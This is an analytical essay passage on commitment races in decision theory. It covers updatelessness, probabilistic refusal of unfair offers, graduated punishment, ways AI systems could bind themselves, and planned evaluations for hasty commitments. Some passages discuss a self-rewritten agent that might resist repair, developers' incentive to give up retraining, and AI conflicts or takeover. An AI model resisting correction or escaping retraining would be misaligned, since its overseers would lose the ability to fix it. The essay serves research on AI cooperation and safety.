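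The approach has a precedent in academic philosophy. Readers pointed to Chris Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), which they summarised as the view that you should estimate what your initial beliefs were, find the plan with the highest expected value by those beliefs, and do your part of it. On this view, you act at each moment as you would have bound yourself to act, even if you have no power to bind your future self. Meacham didn't discuss awareness growth there, but according to one of these readers, a later paper of his did, using an "ur-prior", which one can read as the beliefs you should have had before any evidence. Two groups have therefore arrived at similar views from different directions, and both need an account of what those original beliefs should be.

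Macé and colleagues also ask when an open-minded agent would choose to close its mind for good. It might do so to save computation, because it fears coming to hold beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or because rivals can more easily predict a closed-minded agent, which makes its commitments more effective. The last of these reasons also drives commitment races.

### Demski's defence

Macé and colleagues were concerned with catastrophic commitments. *In defense of open-minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives a different reason for open-mindedness, which is that a strictly updateless agent may never learn anything. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.)

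Suppose the predictor from the coin-toss example comes back every week with the same offer about the same toss. The coin landed tails, so every week he asks for $100. Had it landed heads, he would have given you $10,000 every week that he predicted you would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 a week, so an updateless agent pays every week forever. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 because of what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. Demski expects many people who would gladly pay once to be uneasy by then, and more so if the predictor had used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

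Readers divided over this. Some were happy to go on paying. Demski came to think that another example in the essay made the point better. It shows how an absurd idea in the starting beliefs can control an agent's behaviour. Imagine a world run by lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on the latest information, in the way that CDT and EDT agents do. Suppose that an updateless agent begins by giving a probability of one in a thousand to ending up there, and that the lizards' reward is worth $5 million. It in fact lives on Earth, where the predictor from the coin-toss example approaches it once and asks for $100:

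- A policy of paying is worth 0.999 × $4,950, or about $4,945.
- A policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × $5,000,000, or $5,000.

The agent refuses, which is the opposite of what people expect from an updateless agent. It may know that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards, but this doesn't change its decision, because it judges its policy from a standpoint at which it might still have met them.

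Dai, who first stated updateless reasoning as a decision theory, replied that ordinary agents have similar trouble. Someone who strongly believes a god will reward her after death for never eating apples will never eat one. Demski thinks updateless agents have more trouble, because they can't use what they learn to discount such possibilities. Another reader suggested that for each world with lizards who reward a policy, there may be one with lizards who punish it, and the two would cancel out. Demski conceded overstating the point, but doubts that everything will cancel out.

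Demski suggests that an agent should eventually face facts. It would be updateless relative to beliefs that lag behind its latest ones but keep moving forward. An agent whose beliefs lag by a year, for example, would pay the weekly $100 for about a year and then stop. On tails this costs about $5,200, and on heads it would have brought in about $520,000. Such an agent gets much of the benefit of updatelessness without being stuck forever. Demski offers this to show what strict updatelessness lacks, but doesn't call it a requirement of rationality.

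The underlying argument is about whether an agent should trust its starting beliefs. People who describe a decision problem usually assume that the agent's prior is correct, for example that the coin really is fair. A real agent has no guarantee of this, and it may be unsure which prior it ought to have. Suppose developers have narrowed the right prior for an AI system down to two candidates. They can't tell which is right, but the AI will be able to, and using the wrong one would be a catastrophe. They would surely want the AI to find out which is right and use it.

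A reader objected that an ordinary updateless agent would do this anyway. If one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation will show which is which, the best policy is to do the calculation. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) answers with an example where the best policy is to ignore the evidence.

Suppose developers are sure that humans value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds of each, and their AI will be able to tell which soon after it starts up. Rainbows are easier to produce, so filling the world with the right thing is worth 100 if it is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies. If each set of values concerns only the world in which it is the true one, following the evidence has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows, so an updateless AI follows the evidence.

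But people's values can also cover worlds that might have been. Suppose that people who love puppies care just as much about puppies in the world where humans turned out to love rainbows, and that people who love rainbows care just as much about rainbows in the world where humans turned out to love puppies. Always making rainbows is now worth 200 if rainbows are right and nothing if puppies are, an average of 100. Following the evidence still averages 95. The updateless AI therefore fills the world with rainbows, even after learning for certain that the people around it love puppies.

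Demski's remedy treats the two possibilities as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI acts as an agent that simply followed the evidence would, so neither possibility can end up with less than it would get that way. The puppy side gets 90 from following the evidence and nothing from a world of rainbows, so the AI can't choose the rainbows. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which is the Nash bargaining solution again.

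When the coin-toss offer is repeated, the same method recommends paying some of the times but not all. Suppose you have $500 and the predictor will make the offer five times. If you pay *k* times, you end up with $500 − $100*k* on tails and $500 + $10,000*k* on heads. The product of the two amounts is largest when you pay twice ($300 × $20,500), slightly ahead of paying three times ($200 × $30,500).

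One reader objected that if people really do care equally about both worlds, making rainbows is the right answer, and that the example seems wrong only because humans want the AI to follow a good process for finding out what they value. Demski replied that the 50-50 odds describe our ignorance about our true values, and that those values, whichever they are, do better under the bargain than with a chance of counting for nothing. Demski also admits that the method breaks down when some of the hypotheses are exact opposites, because no change is better under both and the negotiation never gets beyond its fallback. A very broad set of hypotheses will contain many such pairs.

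Soto raised a more general objection, that you can't tell in advance which updates are safe. A rival could punish you for revising your view of which prior is correct, just as it could for revising anything else. Demski was comfortable assuming this away to get clean results, provided that the resulting theory copes reasonably well when the assumption fails. Demski added that an agent faced with many similar decisions can be updateless in some and learn from others. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the agent still faces the same choice between the two in each decision. Demski's point matters more for lock-in, because an agent that is updateless in only some decisions can still find out that it was wrong.

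A strictly updateless agent may also not stay that way. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that it would choose to keep its way of deciding, and suspected that an agent with very broad starting beliefs would see its own learning problem and rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results about the conditions under which several kinds of updateless agents preserve their properties over time.

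### Deferring to a wiser self

Open-minded updatelessness in its original form lets an agent revise its policy when it conceives of new possibilities or finds better principles for setting its priors. Building on a suggestion by Clifton, DiGiovanni (2025) describes "really open-minded updatelessness" in *Clarifying ‘wisdom’*. An agent following it would accept any refinement that a "maximally wise" version of itself would endorse, including changes in its standards of good reasoning.

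A narrow outlook can do harm. For example, Alice is negotiating with Bob over how to split some money and is anxious to avoid a conflict, so she commits to accepting any offer above 20 percent. She hasn't thought of a cleverer policy that Yudkowsky had proposed for such games. If she had, she would have preferred it and been in a stronger position. Bob can exploit her closed mind, which is the reverse of what happened with the predictor.

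The extension makes sense only if the agent can say what "maximally wise" means, and in defining it the agent can repeat the original mistake at a higher level. DiGiovanni imagines an AI system that commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself at time 0 would have wanted. The AI takes this to mean a version with the range of hypotheses, the principles for setting priors and the basic categories that the AI itself has by the time it decides. All of these can improve as the AI learns. Later, however, the AI stops fully accepting Bayesianism, the theory that rational beliefs are probabilities revised by Bayes' rule, and no longer thinks in terms of priors. It has unintentionally locked itself into Bayesianism, because its commitment still requires it to ask which priors it should have had.

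The AI tried to leave everything open but fixed one assumption it didn't notice it was making. A vaguer definition of wisdom would avoid this mistake, but it would give the AI less guidance and make the AI harder for other agents to predict. Being predictable was a large part of why it wanted to be updateless. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can fully specify the right standards in advance, and asks what the least specific definition is that would be good enough to lock in. Which definition is safe may depend on things the agent hasn't yet thought of, and an agent under competitive pressure might lock in some of its decisions before it has worked this out.

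## Can an agent refuse to yield to whoever commits first?

An agent hurries to commit because it expects other agents to yield to its commitment. If nobody yielded, committing first would gain nothing and there would be no race. In a reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky argued that sensible agents don't yield this way, and that commitment races only happen between agents who "act like idiots" when a rival seems to have committed.

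Yudkowsky had a similar suspicion about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The standard view was that two perfectly rational players who know all about each other must both defect in a one-shot game. He doubted that this was the best such players could do, and his search for something better led him to his own decision theory. He recommends the same suspicion of the claim that whichever player commits "logically first" gets $9 and leaves the other with $1.

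The comparison between bargaining and the Prisoner's Dilemma has a weak point. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) points out that both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they only need a way to achieve it. Two people splitting $10 want different splits, and being good at coordinating doesn't determine which one they should choose.

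### Accepting a bad offer some of the time

In an ultimatum game over $10, a responder gets $5 if the proposer knows that she will refuse anything less. But if he honestly thinks his fair share is $5.01 and offers her $4.99, they both get nothing. Yudkowsky's policy, which he explained in a work of fiction, is to refuse low offers just often enough that the proposer doesn't profit from making them.

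Suppose the fair split of $10 is $5 each, and the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6. If the responder accepts with probability 5/6, the proposer averages 5/6 × $6, or $5, the same as from a fair offer. If she accepts slightly less often, he averages slightly less than $5, so he gains nothing by being greedy. If he offers $1 and keeps $9, she accepts with a probability just under 5/9. In general, she accepts an offer of *x* dollars, where *x* is less than 5, with a probability just under 5/(10 − *x*).

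| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Proposer's average (just under) | Responder's average (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 62% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

The responder can widen the margin slightly as offers get worse, so that the proposer does worse the more he tries to take.

When she is offered $4, the policy costs her an average of about 67 cents compared with accepting for certain. Together, the two of them lose an average of $1.67, because one time in six the whole $10 disappears. Flat refusal would cost her the full $4. According to *Probabilistic Negotiation*, Yudkowsky favors leniency because a low offer could be an honest mistake.

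Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes the policy in more detail and extends it to other conflicts. One reader had thought of a simpler rule, accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, so 40 percent for $4. This also makes $5 the proposer's best offer, but a responder offered $4 averages only $1.60. Samin replied that Yudkowsky's version accepts as often as any policy can without giving proposers a reason to make low offers.

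In Chicken, the policy means swerving most of the time. Suppose the other driver has locked her steering and the payoffs are the same as before. If you swerve nine times in ten, she averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1. She would have done better to agree that you both swerve, for a payoff of 0. You average −1.9, compared with −1 if you always swerved and −10 if you never did. The worse the crash, the less often you need to risk it. If the crash payoff were −1,000 for each of you, refusing to swerve one time in a thousand would be enough.

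Samin's responder decides based on what the proposer would gain, regardless of when he fixed his offer. It accepts a $4 offer a little less than five times in six even if the proposer irrevocably bound himself to it last year, so he gained nothing by binding himself. Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which went to war over rival definitions of a fair split, would usually make a deal under this policy.

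However, the refuser has to know how much the other side stands to gain. This is obvious in the $10 game, but it may not be when two AI systems have very different goals. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs simply not to give in, which removes the leniency in the cases where misunderstandings are most likely.

A proposer can also exploit the policy if he can make a second offer. Suppose he opens with $1 and plans to offer $5 if she refuses. He gets $9 with a probability of about 5/9 and $5 otherwise, averaging about $7.22. Samin suggests refusing every opening offer from someone who can come back with a better one, and telling him why. But people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as when their alternative falls through. Nobody in that discussion found a rule that accepts these offers without also rewarding people who deliberately open low.

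### What people do already

Human responders also reject low offers often enough to make them less profitable than higher ones. According to the Arbital entry *Ultimatum Game*, responders in one set of experiments accepted 96 percent of $5 offers, 79 percent of $4 offers, 45 percent of $3 offers and 20 percent of $1 offers. A proposer would therefore average $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4, $3.15 by offering $3 and $1.80 by offering $1. About 85 percent of proposers offer at least $4.

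People reject low offers more often than Yudkowsky's policy requires, and the entry suggests a reason. Suppose you accept $3 offers 70 percent of the time, so a proposer averages $4.90 when he makes you one. Some other people accept them 90 percent of the time, which earns him an average of $6.30. If he can't tell you apart and more than one person in fourteen is of the second kind, he earns more by offering everyone $3 than the $5 he would get from an even split. You then receive low offers because other people accept them more often than you do, and you would have to reject them more often to deter him.

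People also care where a low offer came from. When the experimenter doesn't allow proposers to offer more than $2, responders accept $2 far more often. Considering where an offer came from also answers an objection to the policy of refusing. You should get out of the way of a rolling boulder, since it can't respond to your policy, and one of Samin's readers pointed out that this gives agents a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replies that the refuser should ask why the boulder is there. If someone set it rolling because he expected people to jump aside, it is his demand, and the refuser should treat it as one. The same applies to a company that sends a junior employee with no authority to bargain.

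A refuser also has to tell threats from ordinary consequences. A threat here is a plan to do something the threatener would rather not do, made to change someone else's behaviour. A bank that repossesses the house of someone who stops paying her mortgage is doing what it would want to do anyway, so she gains nothing by defying it. Telling the two apart can take a lot of information about the other side, as can working out who is behind a boulder. The successors that hide their origins would exploit this difficulty.

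### When the threat comes before the knowledge

DiGiovanni's "Fair Policy" is to demand a fair share and refuse unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. DiGiovanni thinks this would solve bargaining only if nearly everyone adopted the policy, or if the other side could be relied on to respond to it in the way that best serves its own interests.

The problem with the latter assumption is timing. Suppose Bob has to fix his offer before he learns anything about the responder. He believes that six people in ten accept anything and the other four never accept less than $5. Offering $5 would get him $5, while offering $1 would get him $9 from six people in ten, or $5.40 on average, so he commits to offering $1. He then meets Alice, who follows Yudkowsky's policy. If Bob had known this, he would have offered her $5. Instead, she gets about 55 cents on average, and 45 percent of the time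 neither of them gets anything.

Threatening Alice makes no sense to anyone who knows her policy, but Bob may still threaten her if he doesn't learn or foresee that policy before he binds himself, or doesn't let it influence him. In 2026, when a reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda pointed to Samin's post as the solution to bargaining, DiGiovanni replied that this possibility was the whole problem. Bob's threat is irrational once he knows Alice's policy, but he might have expected a different one when he made the threat.

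Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that Bob's beliefs are at fault, and that a superintelligent Bob would foresee Alice's policy because it is the sensible one. This is a good answer if Bob is merely ignorant, but a clever Bob may choose not to predict her policy. Alice keeps her policy from depending on Bob's demand because otherwise he could push her around, and Bob can reason the same way about her. DiGiovanni concludes that Alice shouldn't be very confident that Bob will adapt to her when she refuses to adapt to him.

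DiGiovanni also doubts the other assumption, that nearly everyone will adopt the Fair Policy. Capable agents should converge on the most effective way to solve many kinds of problem, but in bargaining the most effective way depends on who the other bargainers are. Two AI systems that dealt with different rivals early on may therefore have learned different lessons. Even agents that accept the same decision theory can differ in how they model the situation and what they expect of others. Some agents may also have to bargain over high stakes well before they reach their full capability.

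One reader objected that experience should teach agents to be fair, since agents that bind themselves to good policies do better. DiGiovanni answered that the benefit comes from being an agent that others treat well *after observing it*. A commitment brings no such benefit if the rival hasn't seen it before making its own. The reader also suggested that you might inspect the other agent's code, find that it refuses excessive demands, and ask for less. But an agent that finds a fixed demand for $9 in your code can just as well conclude that it had better ask for $1.

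Kokotajlo defended a version of refusal in an exchange with DiGiovanni. He pointed out that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, since exploitation means the exploiter benefits. Such an agent may still be badly harmed by agents that carry out their threats for no gain. DiGiovanni agreed, and called the point about exploitation almost trivially true. The hard part is staying safe from agents that have already committed.

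DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, and objects only to the idea that the Fair Policy guarantees this. Fair demands are compatible with more of the agents one might meet than greedy demands are, so greedy demands should be unusual. An agent would probably need extreme values and little to lose before it risked making one.

DiGiovanni seems to be right about timing. But refusing still helps, because Bob's best offer depends on how many people he expects to give in. If he expected only half of them to accept $1, offering it would earn him $4.50 on average, so he would offer $5 instead. Each known refuser makes the next threat a little less attractive. Kokotajlo adds that a bully in a population of refusers may provoke the others into ganging up on it. Refusal therefore works best when it is common and well known, which is least likely to be true of the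 first few AI systems that can bind themselves.

### An easy solution and the flaw in it

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) have no need to rush into commitments when they are so far apart that they can deal with each other only through simulation. Each can take its time, provided that it chooses its commitment before it simulates its rival and before it has done so much computing that its rival no longer has enough computing power to simulate it.

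The post also dismisses the threat from rivals that behave like rocks with an ultimatum painted on them. A real rock has no power, and a rock-like machine was made by a more intelligent agent, so that agent is the one to bargain with. An agent that tries to become like a rock should also choose an ultimatum compatible with those of its rivals, because they won't know what it has become until they too have committed themselves.

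The post appeared in April 2025, and its author soon became less sure of the solution. In a note dated 13 April, the author gave it a 75 percent chance of working, because both sides must settle on a commitment without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to be influenced by it. In a note dated 16 April, the author described a flaw that might be fatal.

The flaw concerns an exception that an agent might add to its policy of resisting ultimatums. Suppose you accept $1 offers 55 percent of the time, to discourage people from making them. Some proposers, however, committed to offering $1 without any idea how you would respond, so your refusals can't discourage them. Accepting their offers every time gets you $1 instead of 55 cents on average. So you add an exception and yield to anyone who committed before they could have known that you would make it. The exception doesn't seem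 to invite more ultimatums, since it excludes everyone it might have tempted.

If everyone adds this exception, an agent that binds itself to a greedy demand in ignorance wins, but only if it doesn't know that this strategy works. Such an agent has a reason to commit while it still knows very little about its rivals, so the commitment race may return in its original form.

A commenter had suggested another reason refusal might work. On this view, you are punishing the earlier decision to become a rock, not negotiating with the rock itself, and your refusal makes such decisions rarer. If many innocent-looking rocks turned out to be schemers who had hidden their past, everyone would come to suspect all rocks, and the disguise would stop working.

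The post's author thought this might be the better account, but wondered how a refusal could influence an agent too simple to simulate the refuser. One possibility is that a complicated mind often decides for simple reasons, which a simpler agent can predict. A child can't follow a tax lawyer's arguments, for example, but can foresee that the lawyer won't hand her car keys to a stranger who demands them. The author found this plausible but remained unsure whether races to commit first end fairly. Yudkowsky and DiGiovanni disagree on the same point, which is how far a policy of refusing can influence agents that committed before they encountered it.

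### Small overlaps

The author of the April 2025 post still defends a more modest claim, which is that two incompatible demands needn't lead to disaster if they overlap only a little. Suppose that two agents each bind themselves to taking 51 percent of a pie before either sees what the other has done. Each also binds itself to a graduated punishment:

1. It destroys whatever the other side takes beyond 49 percent.
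2. For every percentage point by which its own share falls short of 51, it destroys a further half a point of the other's share.

Each agent starts with 50 percent, and the first rule reduces both to 49. Each is now two points short of the 51 it demands, so each destroys one more point of the other's share, which leaves them with 48. They are now three points short, so the further punishment rises from one point to one and a half. The process settles at 47 percent each. Together they lose 6 percent of the pie, a small loss compared with a war.

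The same rules give these results for larger demands:

| Each side demands | Each side ends up with | Share of the pie destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 67% or more | nothing | all of it |

The losses are three times the overlap between the demands, so two AI systems that each demand 60 percent would still lose a lot. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's version of that clash, though, they might have been left with nothing.

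Without the second rule, which may look spiteful, the other side would lose nothing by being greedy. Suppose you destroyed only what it took beyond 49 percent. It could demand 70 percent, and it would get 70 if you had asked for just 30. If you had asked for 51, it would still end up with 49, the most it could have got from you anyway. If both sides follow the second rule, a demand for 70 against a demand for 51 leaves the greedy side with 28 percent and the other with 9.

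Graduated punishments improve on commitments that lead to all-out war as soon as they clash, because each side's losses grow with the size of its misjudgement. But both sides must have chosen such punishments before they met, and their guesses about each other must be close. The post predicts that superintelligent agents' guesses would be close but doesn't show why. DiGiovanni favours another safeguard, the safe Pareto improvement, which leaves every party at least as well off whatever it demands.

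### Whose idea of fairness?

Yudkowsky's policy assumes that each agent already has its own idea of fairness, and it is supposed to limit what agents lose when those ideas differ. *Ultimatum Game* argues that nobody gains by exaggerating their fair share, since others will refuse just often enough to cancel the benefit, and that nobody gains by understating it either.

Soto doubts that agents will settle on one notion of fairness, or on notions similar enough to avoid conflict. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto writes that agents which start with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies, much as agents with different ideas of fairness make incompatible demands. Soto thinks it begs the question to reply that they should all use the correct decision theory and pick the nicest stable outcome, because the worry is that they will disagree about which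 outcome is nicest.

A reader then described a way for two programs to play Chicken. Each first tries to agree on an outcome that both regard as best for the pair. If that fails, each program makes sure that its opponent's expected payoff is slightly lower than the opponent would have got under the outcome the program itself considers best. This generalizes Yudkowsky's policy. Soto found the intuition attractive, but asked why sticking to your idea of fairness should persuade the other player to adopt it. The other player might do something more aggressive, such as punishing everyone whose notion of fairness is too far from its own.

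The table of acceptance rates assumes that both sides get nothing after a refusal. Suppose a proposer sincerely believes he is due $6 and punishes anyone who refuses him by destroying $20 of her property. A responder who accepts his $4 offer five times in six now averages 5/6 × $4 − 1/6 × $20, which is zero. If she always accepted, she would get $4. Her policy makes his demand unprofitable, but he isn't seeking a profit. He thinks he is defending a principle and sees her as the bully.

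One of Samin's readers raised a related worry about real negotiations, which cover many things at once. The policy wastes little when two people differ over a dollar or two, but in a real negotiation their ideas of fairness may be so far apart that refusing in proportion is almost as bad as never giving in. You could revise your idea of fairness when others keep rejecting it, but a patient opponent could then train you to expect less. Samin thinks that adults bargaining with aliens probably shouldn't revise it at all, and certainly not toward anything lopsided. That protects them from manipulation but leaves honest disagreements unresolved.

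### Beyond simple rules

Nobody has derived Yudkowsky's policy from a worked-out decision theory. He was describing properties that a solution should have. *Ultimatum Game* acknowledges that there is no formal solution, and Yudkowsky told Dai that there is a structural problem here that he doesn't know how to resolve. Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. The best anyone can do may be to try to win the race as cleverly as possible, with some trading and cooperation along the way.

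Kokotajlo went further in a later comment. He suspects that no simple algorithm in the family of CDT, EDT and updateless decision theory would do well in a realistic setting, where many different agents interact for a long time, learn about each other and rewrite themselves. Most people might do better there than the best such algorithm. He hopes he is wrong, but he thinks researchers should consider agents that don't run on a simple algorithm.

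He suggests imagining a wise and virtuous person, with her remaining faults removed, who has a secure place to think and every tool she wants. She could consult the formal theories whenever they seemed useful. He also suggests an ordinary maximiser with a built-in test for whether a plan would let others exploit it, which it uses to rule out plans. A clever enough opponent might find cases that the test misses. The agent could keep improving the test, as judges reinterpret a constitution, as long as it also applied the test to its own reasoning about how to change it.

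Kokotajlo also proposes that an agent could make one cautious early commitment to keep learning but avoid working out what potentially hostile agents will do until it understands bargaining better. This would postpone the danger, since an agent weakens its position by thinking about its rivals, not by thinking in general. The proposal resembles the advice in the April 2025 post and has the same weakness, which is that an agent may stumble on the facts it is trying to avoid.

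These ideas make Kokotajlo fairly optimistic. In *The Commitment Races problem* he wrote about agents that care only about the future consequences of each choice, and he now thinks such agents will tend to become a different kind of agent once they understand the problem. Evolved creatures, and machines that learn from them, usually start out with some resistance to bullying anyway. He expects a society of advanced AI systems to cooperate better than ours does. He still counts the problem among his highest priorities.

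Dai challenged this optimism by noting that many people give in to empty threats, governments often negotiate with terrorists, and most philosophers seem to have two-boxing intuitions. AI systems that learn from people how to make decisions and respond to threats, or defer to people on these matters, may do no better. Kokotajlo replied that most people would pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Dai answered that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working, whereas a superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI system loyal to it and let that system take over.

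Kokotajlo agreed that AI systems that defer to people would be about as good at this as those people are. He puts much of the probability of a really nasty conflict arising from AI, perhaps most of it, on cases where AI systems defer to people in this way. He puts another large part on developers building a purely consequence-driven agent, knowingly or not, and releasing it before it has had time to become a different kind of agent.

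## Are AI systems able and inclined to bind themselves early?

A commitment race needs agents that can and would bind themselves before thinking carefully. Early AI systems might lack the ability or the inclination. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that agents with the power to make commitments were "not yet widespread" in 2025, and that researchers should study the risks and benefits before such agents become common. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of an "arms race" in which assistants from different companies compete to make commitments that others will believe.

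### Ways for a machine to tie its hands

An AI system could bind itself or a successor in at least four ways:

| Device | Who can undo it | How others can check it | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights or code | Whoever can restore, retrain or switch off the system | With difficulty | Developers change models routinely |
| Subagents with fixed, readable instructions | Whoever controls the computer they run on | By reading the instructions and confirming that nobody has swapped them | Mostly in experiments |
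| Contracts that software carries out | Often nobody | By reading the contract on a public ledger | In use, mainly for payments |
| Rules that developers train in | The developer | By testing the system or trusting the developer | Normal practice |

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A system with access to its weights could train itself, or a successor, to refuse any share below 60 percent. But that would not bind the people in charge of it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the user can shut the agent down. Restoring the old version can be just as easy. When researchers trained Kimi in games against its own copies, they used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and stores the changes in a small add-on. Removing the add-on restores the old Kimi. Rivals would also have trouble confirming such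 a change, because they can't tell a system's bargaining position by looking at its weights.

A short program is easier to inspect than a whole AI system. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI system that deploys subagents, which act on its behalf, and binds them to instructions that others can audit. A system buying a house could leave the purchase to fifty lines of code that caps offers at $16,000, and send the seller a copy of the code.

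Language models can read code like this fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Models have improved a great deal since then.

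It is harder to know that the program you read is the one that will act. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that others may be unable to inspect all of the code, and that its owner may change it afterward. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing the code may also be impractical. The seller in the example has to trust whoever controls the buyer's computer, or find someone neutral to run the program.

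Contracts that software carries out come closest to an irrevocable commitment. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party controls, and it moves money when its conditions are met. An AI system can use one to promise payment to another AI system, which can read the contract on the blockchain. Schelling's house buyer could write his bet as a smart contract today, and so could an AI system with money, since the technology needs no special adaptation for AI.

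But the contract would need a trustworthy source for the sale price. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* names this as the main limitation, because many agreements depend on facts about the physical world that a blockchain can't observe. People also need assurance that the software does what it should. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) describes providing this through cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly or through monitoring backed by penalties. The paper also mentions a $20 million loss caused by someone exploiting lopsided payoffs in such commitments.

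An agent that misunderstands its user might commit funds to a project the user doesn't support. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "rollbacks", tools for cancelling an agent's actions, much as banks void fraudulent payments. Merchants may resist rollbacks because they make sales less certain, and users who can count on them may supervise their agents less carefully. Rollbacks also weaken commitments in general. If the buyer can cancel his bet afterwards, the seller has no reason to believe he won't pay more.

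Finally, developers can train a rule into a system before anyone uses it. Outsiders who want to rely on the rule can test the system, but a test covers only the situations the testers think of. Outsiders could instead ask an auditor for a certificate, but certificates can be unreliable. The company TrustARC certified the privacy policies of websites, often without checking them, and one study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

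### Correction from outside

Somebody can still undo each of these devices except the software contract. Even if a system can no longer change its decision theory through its own reflection, its developers can reconsider it. For example, a CDT agent that has rewritten itself as Son-of-CDT will never drop its exception for old predictions on its own, and it might resist a repair, but a developer who notices the exception can still retrain the model.

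Retraining seems to change current systems easily, at least in what they say. Kimi drifted towards CDT after only 70 steps of training. When researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 tries before the training and 18 of 20 afterwards. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* also describes a second version of the question, which asks whether LessWrong, a web forum whose members often favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma. Kimi answered no every time, before and after the training. An attitude that depends this much on wording is far from locked in, and more training could presumably reverse it.

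This is probably the best reason not to worry much about lock-in for 2026 systems, but it is weaker for systems that act with little supervision.

Retraining changes a system's future behavior, but it can't undo what the system has already done, such as paying out money under a contract or carrying out a threat. The developer also can't retrain stolen copies of the system, or successors running on computers outside its control.

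People who can intervene don't always do so. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it but decided to trust it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites the case as a warning about rigid automated decisions. The report adds that a few agents' commitments could set off others across a network, which would leave people even less time to intervene.

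Rivals also have less reason to give in to an AI system's demand if the developer can reverse it next week. This gives a developer that wants its system to bargain well some reason to give up the power to retrain it, or to appear to do so. No developer is known to have acted on this incentive, and most would have strong reasons to keep control of their models.

People may also be the source of the mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of a rule that sounds prudent. To keep their AI system under control, some developers strictly prohibit it from changing its values without human approval. A war between AI systems then wipes out humanity. The surviving system could make its future conflicts less destructive by adopting an extra goal for its enemies to threaten in place of what it really cares about, but nobody is left to approve the change. The developers could have made an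 exception for this one kind of change when the system cannot check in with people.

The extra goal is a kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), which leaves no side worse off. The scenario is extreme, but a milder version could happen. Suppose a developer is convinced by Yudkowsky's policy for dealing with unfair offers and trains a system to follow it, with no other safeguards. If a rival has already committed itself without knowing about the policy, the two may end up in the conflict the developer was trying to prevent. Retraining doesn't help, because the developer, like the contented agent, judges the rule by the rule itself and sees nothing to correct.

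If AI systems consult people before binding themselves, both would have to be wrong in the same way for a bad commitment to go ahead. That is less likely than either being wrong alone, but not very unlikely, since the systems learn from people and people disagree about decision theory. The simplest precaution is to tell AI systems to be careful with binding decisions when they can't consult anyone, and to make sure the people they do consult understand the problem.

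### Testing for hasty commitments

Researchers could test inclination directly by offering a model an irreversible commitment and checking whether it accepts without looking for something better. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a plan for tests of this kind, which look for behaviour that would rule out an SPI later. The plan divides the possible failures into two groups.

Some failures are behavioural. A model might make or recommend a commitment that blocks an SPI, including when a user asks it to, or fail to suggest an SPI when one is clearly called for.

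The others are failures of thought:

- The model misunderstands what an SPI is, even with a definition in front of it.
- It understands the idea but reasons badly about it, for example by rejecting an SPI because it is confused about the other side's incentives.
- It is overconfident, and treats questions that divide the experts as settled.
- It makes a high-stakes decision without first finding out about such arrangements, although it has a clear reason to and enough time and tools.

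The last of these is very close to what Kokotajlo fears, except that his agents are short of time. A model that fails when it has plenty of time would presumably do no better under time pressure.

The researchers plan to begin with simple conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents. After that they would use richer settings, including *Welfare Diplomacy*, a variant of a board game about alliances and war, and Project Kahn, a simulated nuclear crisis. They are looking for narrow, unmistakable errors, partly because training a model to avoid commitments in general might make it too slow to accept good ones, including commitments to SPIs. They expect that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and they aren't sure how much they can learn about later models from today's.

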